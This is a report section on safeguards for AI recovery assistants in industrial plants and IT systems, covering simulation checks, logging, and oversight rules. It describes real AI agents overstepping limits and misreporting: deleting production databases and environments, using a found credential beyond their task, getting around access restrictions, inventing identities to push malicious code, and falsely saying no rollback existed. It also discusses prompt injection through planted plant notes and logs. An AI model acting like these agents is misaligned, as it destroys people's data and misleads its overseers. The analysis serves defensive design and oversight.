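Checking that a command is within its permitted range gives much weaker protection than checking its effects in a simulation. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. Without an added check, the assistant lowered the drum's level setpoint to a permitted value, and the controller drew off more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an assistant. With the simulation check, the assistant instead reduced the feed rate and changed a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

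Even a simulation catches only the harm it measures within the time it covers. T4 in this study uses a safety margin, which for an upper limit $L$ is

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $s$ is the current value. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The column pressure is normally 1.0 bar and its limit is 1.35 bar, so at 1.14 bar the margin is 0.6. T4 refuses an action if it would cross a limit within 30 minutes, or if it would reduce the plant's smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing.

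An action can therefore waste energy or spoil the product and still pass, as long as the pressures, temperatures and levels stay far enough from their limits. Small reductions in margin can also add up, because each comparison starts from the plant's current state. Three successive actions that each reduce the margin by 0.2 would take it from 1 to 0.4. An operator could prevent this by also limiting the total change over several hours.

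The simulations in this study used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults. A real digital twin has to estimate the plant's condition from imperfect sensors, so a false reading that the monitoring misses could also make a harmful action look safe in the simulation.

### Trusted sources in a plant

The assistant also relies on documents and notes that it cannot test in a simulation. Most of them come from staff or known suppliers, so they count as trusted, but each can be wrong for different reasons. The table gives invented examples.

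| Source | How it can be wrong | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Piping drawing | A crew moved a valve and nobody updated the drawing | Inspect the pipe or the record of modifications |
| Sensor | Its reading has drifted since the last calibration | Compare it with an independent sensor |
| Operator's note | "Valve 3 sticks" was true last night, but the day shift repaired it | Ask the current shift or test the valve |
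| Vendor manual | It describes an older version of the pump | Match the manual to the installed pump |

Vyas and Mercangöz's tests did not include the first problem, because software generated the drawings from the simulator. In a real plant, someone must gather drawings, limits and interlock lists from many documents and convert them into a knowledge graph. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, this is usually the largest cost of deployment, and people still have to review what software extracts from safety-critical documents. If the software misread a pressure limit of 3.5 bar as 35 bar, the planner and the safety check might both use the wrong number.

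The tutorial also warns that text from the plant can expose a model to prompt injection, so operators' notes and maintenance tickets need the same field-by-field labels as the shop's logs.

The model's own diagnosis should not count as evidence. The ADMIT gates that Vyas and Mercangöz tested treat it as an untrusted hypothesis and require the assistant to support an action by citing measurements or other trusted records.

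### The December 2025 principles

CISA, Australia's ASD and partners from five other countries wrote voluntary principles for owners of critical infrastructure. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because the models can produce plausible but false information.

The agencies advise owners to know where their plant data is stored and who can read or change it, including vendors. They single out network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents for protection because these stay useful to an attacker for years. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back in. An assistant that investigates with read-only access can work this way, but one that changes setpoints needs a path into the plant, which the operator has to protect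 separately.

The agencies hold humans responsible for safety and recommend limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They say staff should be able to check the AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to run the plant manually if the system fails. Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. The assistant in OperAItor acted without human approval, which goes beyond what the agencies recommend for real plants.

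Owners should log the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, so that investigators can trace its decisions. The logs should also list the AI system under its own identity. The agencies acknowledge that current tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be adequate for operational technology.

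## What have real failures shown?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents contributed to at least four failures on live systems for which a company involved confirmed the main facts. Most of the agents were coding tools, and none appears to have been built specifically for recovery, though at least one was trying to repair a fault. The failures are still relevant because they show what happens when an AI system that has wide permissions, or whose advice people trust, makes a mistake.

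### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software that a user describes in ordinary language. While Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was testing it, the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent all changes (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

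Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in the development environment, where programmers build and test, had deleted data from the live production system. The agent therefore had write access to both environments, and the freeze did not block its command. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

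The agent then gave Lemkin false information about the recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had told him a database rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every earlier version. The rollback worked. Accounts differ on how easy it was. Fortune describes a manual recovery, while Masad, whom NDTV quotes, mentioned backups that a user can restore with one click. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer or had no information about the backups.

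During an outage, a false claim of this kind could cause more damage than the deletion. An engineer who believes the data is gone may build a new database over the copy she could have restored. The backup system can report whether a backup exists, so a provenance record should list that system, not the model, as the source.

The agent also said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. News reports repeated this, but it is only the agent's claim. Most of the public evidence is Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him. An audit log could have recorded which credential the agent used and whether any software checked for the freeze. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent's reasons.

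### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025 an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

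Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* reports that, according to employees, Amazon often gave its AI tools the same access as human operators, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, so the agent may have been attempting a repair.

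Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that a role had the wrong permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. The company described the interruption as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

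These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon's public reply does not address the reported deletion, and the newspaper's sources also described missing controls. If Kiro chose to delete the environment and the role allowed it, both the choice and the role contributed to the damage. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but its reply does not address whether a person would have been as likely to choose deletion.

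The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. However, Financial Express quotes an earlier statement in which the company attributed "both instances" to user error and said the second had not affected any customer-facing AWS service. Too little is known about the second event to draw any lesson from it.

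AWS wrote an internal report on the Cost Explorer interruption but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A good audit log would settle most of the dispute over whether AI was the cause, because it would record the role's permissions at the time, any approval Kiro requested, and the commands that ran. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, a form of separation of duties, while maintaining that AI was not to blame.

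### An outdated wiki, March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that prevented customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon stated that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The statement does not identify the incident, so it may not have been the six-hour outage.

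The wiki was internal, like the old runbook in the checkout case, so source separation would probably have let its content through. A provenance record showing the page's age and version could have warned the engineer, but only if she saw it and took the time to check.

According to Amazon, an engineer acted on the tool's advice, so the tool contributed to an outage even though it had no permission to change anything. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. A policy gate that limits how much one change can affect might have contained the mistake even if nobody had detected the bad advice.

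Other parts of the story remain disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that changes to critical parts of the shop would face "controlled friction". Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

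### PocketOS, April 2026

The clearest case of a repair that went wrong happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the following sequence for Friday 24 April:

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing.
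2. It found that a credential did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

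On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway later recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reported.

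The two companies disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a workspace or a project existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Besides such limits on where a program may act, Crane wanted limits on what it may do, so that a token for changing web addresses could not delete storage. With such a limit, the agent's request would have failed.

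They also describe the backups differently. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the user interface, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could restore anything. An operator should find out before an incident which copies exist and who can restore them.

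Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has now added the same delay to direct requests.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but the exact request, which both companies published, is much stronger evidence. Railway's software accepted that request as it would any other with a valid token. Because the agent had no identity of its own, Railway's log may not have shown whether the agent or its user sent the request.

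### Wrong inference, excess permission and hostile input

None of the published accounts of these four cases mentions an attacker or planted text. The table lists the agent's error separately from the permission that allowed the error to cause damage.

| Case | Wrong inference | Permission or missing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Cause of the deletion unknown; later, that no rollback was possible | Development agent could change production data |
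| Kiro | Reportedly, that deleting the environment was the best course | Role broader than intended; reportedly no second approval |
| Amazon's retail site | That an outdated wiki page still applied | One engineer's error could spread too far |
| PocketOS | By the agent's own account, that only staging would change | Token covered the whole account |

These cases support authorisation more strongly than any other safeguard, because operators can't prevent every wrong inference but can limit in advance what an assistant is able to destroy by acting on one. Provenance would have mattered most for the wiki and for the Replit agent's claim about backups. Source separation would probably have made no difference in any of these cases, so the argument for it still rests on laboratory attacks.

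Past failures don't show that hostile input is a minor danger. Few assistants have had permission to change live systems, so attackers have had little to gain from deceiving them. An operator who kept no record of which text came from outside could also mistake a successful attack for an ordinary wrong diagnosis.

These four cases show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Two became public because the customer posted about them, and two because journalists heard from employees or obtained internal documents. The cases exclude companies that lost data quietly, and all the times an agent made a correct repair or a gate stopped a bad one. Two of the four also come from one company. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may well have the data to test this, but an outsider would need to know how many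 changes were made with and without such tools, and what share of each failed.

Every account also comes from an interested party. Amazon and Replit sell the agents involved, Railway was defending its service, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. Public registers of AI incidents do not remove this problem and can add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in such a register, describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin had reported that the rollback worked. Anyone who counts incidents from a register should check the original statements first.

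### Eighty-four days

An organisation may also remain unaware of a failure that affects it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The incidents are relevant here only for what they show about records, because the agents were not recovery assistants.

In June an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around restrictions on an Australian government portal and read non-public files. The portal is for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The material it accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

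Most of the dates below come from documents that the government later tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* is the source for the report made to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
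|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and report it to the Signals Directorate | 89 |
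| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 93 |

OpenAI had enough data to reconstruct the access. It later told the agency by email that the agent had read parts of program files, listed other files and created a small test file. But nobody found the incident in those records until a review of billions of runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to notify the agency, and its email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours.

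The Australian side did not detect the access at all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Two logs give no protection if neither party examines its own. The checkout shop should therefore compare its own records every day, not just after an incident.

Two other incidents in 2026 came to light much sooner. Infosecurity Magazine describes an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI identified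 its own agents as the source.

Late notice can also mean that logs are routinely deleted before anyone knows to look at them. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that many organisations keep logs for 90 days. He has a commercial interest because he sells security services, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Under a 90-day limit, the portal's entries for 18 June would have expired on 16 September, one day after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. He also gives a delay of about four months for an incident involving Google's Gemini, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

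## What do laws and standards require?

How long an operator must keep an assistant's logs depends on the industry, the country and the harm a failure could cause. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must keep the logs of a high-risk AI system for at least six months. Power companies in North America must keep certain security logs for 90 days. An online shop that handles payment cards must keep its logs for a year under its contracts with the card industry. These rules were not written for recovery assistants, so an operator has to work out which apply and what they don't cover.

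### When is an assistant high-risk under the AI Act?

Most of the Act's relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. A recovery assistant can fall into this class through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

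The EU changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, gives the new wording. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

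The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. But whether a tool is a safety component doesn't depend on the provider's description. A tool that sets water pressure would be a safety component if a wrong setting could hurt people, even if the provider described it as a productivity aid.

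The following table applies the rules to invented assistants. The classifications are readings of the text, not rulings by a regulator.

| Assistant | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs an online shop's checkout | No | The shop is not on the list, and a failure mainly costs sales |
| Restarts failed services at a cloud provider | Usually not | Cloud computing is critical digital infrastructure, but the purpose is to keep the service running |
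| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | The Act's introduction gives this as an example of a safety component |
| Changes pressure settings at a waterworks | Probably | A wrong setting could endanger people |
| Changes valve settings in a chemical plant | Not through Annex III | The list does not include chemical production |

The chemical plant's omission is surprising, since its assistant could do far more harm than most others in the table. The assistant could still be high-risk by a second route, which covers AI systems used as safety components of certain products, such as pressure equipment, if the product requires a third-party safety assessment. A general-purpose assistant that an operator connects to its own plant may fall outside both routes.

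The waterworks case is also open to dispute. If an independent interlock stops the pumps before the pressure becomes dangerous, the operator could argue that a failure of the assistant endangers nobody. The definition does not address this argument. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and an operator in this position should consult them.

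The Act's introduction also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An assistant that only responds to cyberattacks on a power grid would therefore not be high-risk under Annex III, but one that repairs ordinary faults in the same grid might be.

An assistant on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only sorts incoming alerts might qualify. An assistant that recommends a valve setting probably would not, even if it has no permission to change anything, because its advice may materially influence the decision. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning before putting the system into service and must register the system.

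### Who has the duties, and from when?

The Act gives most design duties to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and most duties about how the system is used to the deployer, which uses it. The definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A water company that builds an assistant around a purchased model and runs it under its own name may therefore be both provider and deployer. If so, it cannot leave the design duties to the company that sold it the model.

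The duties for systems on the Annex III list will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the EU first planned. Those for safety components of products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies need in order to comply are late.

### What must a high-risk assistant log?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs must help detect risks and significant modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

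The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other system, the logging must provide a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A waterworks could argue that this requires logging the complete input to the model, or that a list of commands is enough. Article 12 does not mention model inputs or protection against tampering.

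Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the vendor may have the input logs while the plant has the records of what each valve did. The operator then needs a contract that gives it access to both.

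Six months would have covered OpenAI's 84-day delay in reporting its agent's access to the Medicare portal, but it might not be enough for a lawsuit or an insurance claim.

### What oversight and security does the Act require?

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

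The Act lets the degree of oversight depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, so it does not require somebody to approve every action in advance. An assistant that changes settings by itself could comply if an operator can follow its actions and stop it in time. Whether an operator could do so depends on the plant, since some faults leave only a few minutes to react.

Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification. It does not otherwise require separation of duties, so one person could approve a dangerous valve setting alone without breaching it.

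Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A false diagnosis planted in a log fits this description well. But the article does not specify the measures, so a provider could choose a filter that misses such text instead of separating the sources.

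A provider may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The European Parliament and Council confirm that a high-risk system that fulfils the Act's essential requirements counts as compliant, as far as its declaration of conformity covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This declaration does not replace the operator's testing of whether planted text can change a repair.

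The Act also defines serious incidents, which include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. A wrong repair that interrupts the water supply until somebody reverses it may not meet that description, but the repair would still count as a serious incident if it seriously harmed property, the environment or somebody's health.

### The two logging standards

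Harmonised standards turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging. The European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to it and covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

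Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. By November, the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, listed the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European edition as a final draft. The year in the number suggests that the international text is finished, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft that month. An operator should confirm the status with ISO before naming the standard in a contract.

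According to VDE's clause-by-clause description, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has three triggers for log entries: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Entries for errors also contain the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps. The draft requires rules on who can read, write or delete logs, but doesn't prescribe a fixed format.

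Much of this would help someone investigating the checkout rollback, because the entries would show when an engineer intervened and what the system tried after a failure. VDE's summary does not mention the source of each piece of evidence, who could have written it or the version of the approval rules. Companies may adapt the draft's sample data structure, so an operator could add these.

### The American control catalogue

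NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. US federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Eight of its controls closely match the safeguards. The last column shows how they apply to the checkout case.

| Control | What it requires | In the checkout case |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system enforces approved permissions | The gate refuses the assistant's database change |
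| AC-4, information flow enforcement | The system enforces rules on where information may flow | The visitor's text cannot reach the planning model |
| AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation identifies duties that need different people, and sets permissions to match | The assistant proposes the rollback and the engineer approves it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users and programs get only the access their tasks need | The assistant has no database administrator's credentials |
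| AU-3, content of audit records | Each record shows what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | An entry links the rollback to the executor and the engineer |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Nobody can read, change or delete logs without permission | The assistant cannot edit the log |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Strong evidence ties a chosen action to the person or program that performed it | The engineer cannot plausibly deny approving the script |
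| AU-12, audit record generation | The system produces records for the events the organisation has chosen | The gate, the executor and the deployment system each write entries |

AC-4 could support source separation, but the organisation has to write the flow rules itself. Many organisations use the control to stop confidential data from leaving a system. A recovery assistant also needs rules that stop untrusted text from influencing a privileged program. An organisation with only a rule against leaks can report that it has implemented AC-4 and still leave the checkout assistant exposed.

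None of the eight controls requires provenance for a recommendation. The "source" in AU-3 is the source of the event, which need not include the log line or runbook that led the assistant to propose the rollback. Another control, SR-4, covers provenance, but NIST wrote it for supply chains. It would help the shop trace where a software component came from, but the shop would have to extend it to cover the evidence behind a recommendation.

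NIST calls a set of controls adapted to one kind of system an overlay. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together. The proposal outlined these uses but did not contain finished controls for agents. Operators should check that an overlay is final before relying on it. Until it is, they have to adapt NIST's general catalogue of controls themselves.

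The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, is a voluntary list of requirements that testers can verify. It requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to make access decisions. AC-3 leaves room for a developer to count the model's own refusal as enforcement, but the AISVS rule does not. Jing's tests of instructed models show why this matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* recommends the same division, and that the operator also record which permissions were in force when the agent acted.

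### The October 2026 practices

Three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The ten voluntary practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, so a company that runs a recovery assistant is at most a secondary audience.

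NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to limit an agent's access to what its task requires, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build a quick way to stop it. They also advise developers to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The deletion at PocketOS supports this assumption.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises advice that operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. The agent should not be able to interfere with the monitoring or the logs, and the monitors need protection from hostile text in the agent's output.

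After an incident, the operator should be able to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning traces from tamper-resistant, timestamped logs. It should also keep a record of the actions that its controls rejected. In the checkout case, this record would include the refused database downgrade, which a log of completed changes would omit. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting the agent, the operator should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

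### Do the practices leave out victims and injected text?

The practices define a control incident as a significant "uninstructed" action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA therefore classify actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

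In the checkout case, a database downgrade would fall outside the definition of a control incident if the assistant was following the visitor's planted advice. It could be a control incident if the assistant got around the gate and downgraded the database on its own initiative. This distinction helps a developer who wants to know whether the model departed from its task. It is much less useful to the shop in the first hour, when nobody knows whether the planted text influenced the assistant.

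The co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, criticises this exclusion and the focus on AI developers. By his account, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected. He also objects that the recommended monitoring omits the identities, access tokens and similar permissions that a deployed agent uses to act on other companies' systems.

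His first objection is only partly fair. The agencies point out that a cybersecurity incident is defined differently, as one that targets the system, and that one event can fit both definitions. A company attacked through planted text can still use the ordinary guidance on cyberattacks. Under the practices, developers should also notify affected parties and set up channels for reports from outsiders, but there is little guidance to help those outsiders detect an agent or preserve their own evidence. The objection about identities is stronger, as the dispute over Amazon's Kiro shows.

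Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reported on 1 May that the cybersecurity and intelligence agencies of five countries had issued guidance on AI agents. This guidance came before the practices, although National Law Review calls the practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of AI agents. The guidance covers agents in critical infrastructure and defence, so it is closer to the work of a recovery assistant. The agencies list excessive privileges and unclear accountability among the risks, and advise organisations to introduce agents in small steps.

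Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. Lawyers predict in National Law Review that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. An operator that ignores the practices may have to explain why after an accident.

### Electricity: a binding rule in detail

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid. They are binding in the United States, where regulators can fine companies that breach them. The standards cover computer equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the operation of the grid within 15 minutes. They would probably cover a recovery assistant that can open circuit breakers from a control centre, but probably not one that only reads exported data on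 the business network and writes reports.

CIP-007 contains the main logging rules. How many of them apply depends on how much damage the system could cause, and a major control centre has to follow all four:

1. Log successful logins, failed logins and other failed access attempts, and malicious code, as far as the equipment can detect and record them.
2. Raise an alert when the system detects malicious code or when logging fails.
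3. Keep these logs for at least the last 90 days, where technically feasible.
4. Review a summary or sample of the logged events at least every 15 days, to look for incidents that nobody has noticed.

The fourth rule addresses the problem at the Medicare portal, where the Australian side never detected the agent's access. The alert in the second rule would reveal that a log has stopped. However, 90 days is only slightly longer than OpenAI took to report the Medicare access.

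The minimum log for a recovery action would record that the assistant logged in at 14:46, but it need not record most of what an investigator needs, such as which measurements the assistant read, what it recommended and who agreed.

Another standard, CIP-010, covers part of this gap. The company must keep a record of the software installed on important systems, and must authorise and document any change that departs from it. For the systems with the highest potential impact, it must normally also test the change first. This rule would cover a rollback to an earlier release, but not opening a breaker, which could cut off power to a town but leaves the software unchanged. The company's operating procedures have to determine who may approve opening a breaker.

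### Card payments

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, probably applies to the checkout shop, although the AI Act's high-risk duties and the CIP standards don't. Card companies and banks enforce PCI DSS by contract. For systems that handle card data, it requires organisations to keep audit logs for a year, with the last three months immediately available, and to protect the logs from changes. Any change to a live system needs documented approval by an authorised person, a security test and a way to return to a secure state. The shop would breach the standard if its assistant downgraded the database without this approval, whether the idea came from a visitor or from an old runbook.

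### What remains up to the operator?

Neither the AI Act nor the CIP standards require a provenance record for each recommendation. Article 10 of the Act mentions the origin of data, but only for data that developers use to train and test a model. The Act's closest rule for a running system is Article 13, under which deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An engineer could reasonably argue that she cannot interpret advice without knowing where it came from, but the article does not explicitly require this information. The Act also gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but that right does not apply to critical infrastructure.

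Article 15 provides a firmer basis for source separation, because planted text is an input designed to make the model make a mistake. The provider still chooses the method.

NIST may narrow the gap on provenance. According to MeriTalk, it is considering updates to its log management guidance that would cover provenance and forensic evidence, and it plans to adapt its incident response guidance to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop asked for better traceability across an agent's steps and for ways to contain an agent through its permissions. Any resulting guidance would probably be voluntary for private companies.

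| Safeguard | Binding rules | Voluntary texts | What the binding rules do not spell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | AI Act, Article 10: origin of training and test data | SP 800-53, SR-4: provenance of components and their data | The evidence behind each recommendation |
| Source separation | AI Act, Article 15: measures against manipulated inputs, where appropriate | SP 800-53, AC-4, if the operator writes suitable flow rules | Keeping untrusted text from steering a privileged system |
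| Authorisation | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: human oversight; CIP-010: authorised software changes; PCI DSS, by contract: approved changes | SP 800-53, AC-3, AC-5 and AC-6; AISVS; October 2026 practices | A second person for dangerous physical actions; approval tied to the exact command |
| Audit log | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: automatic logs, kept for six months; CIP-007: security logs, kept for 90 days; PCI DSS, by contract: logs kept for a year | SP 800-53, AU-3, AU-9, AU-10 and AU-12; ISO/IEC 24970; October 2026 practices | The model's complete input; a check that no entries are missing |

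## How can an operator show that the safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The rules leave so much to the operator that complying with them is weak evidence that an assistant is safe. Suppose the checkout shop wants its assistant to roll back bad releases without asking, so that the service doesn't stay down while an engineer wakes up. The shop then has to make a safety argument that an outsider can check.

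### An assurance case for unattended rollbacks

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such arguments automatically, describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims in which evidence supports the lowest claims, and these support the claim at the top.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim specify the versions of the system and model, the tools, the authority, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. "The assistant is safe" is therefore too vague. The shop could claim instead:

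> The assistant may roll back the checkout service to its previous release without approval, once per incident, under policy version 32 and with the model and prompt versions listed here. The current release must be less than a day old, must not be a security fix and must not have changed the format of stored orders. Fewer than 3% of these rollbacks will do harm that an engineer would have prevented.

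The next table gives the argument for this claim in short form.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
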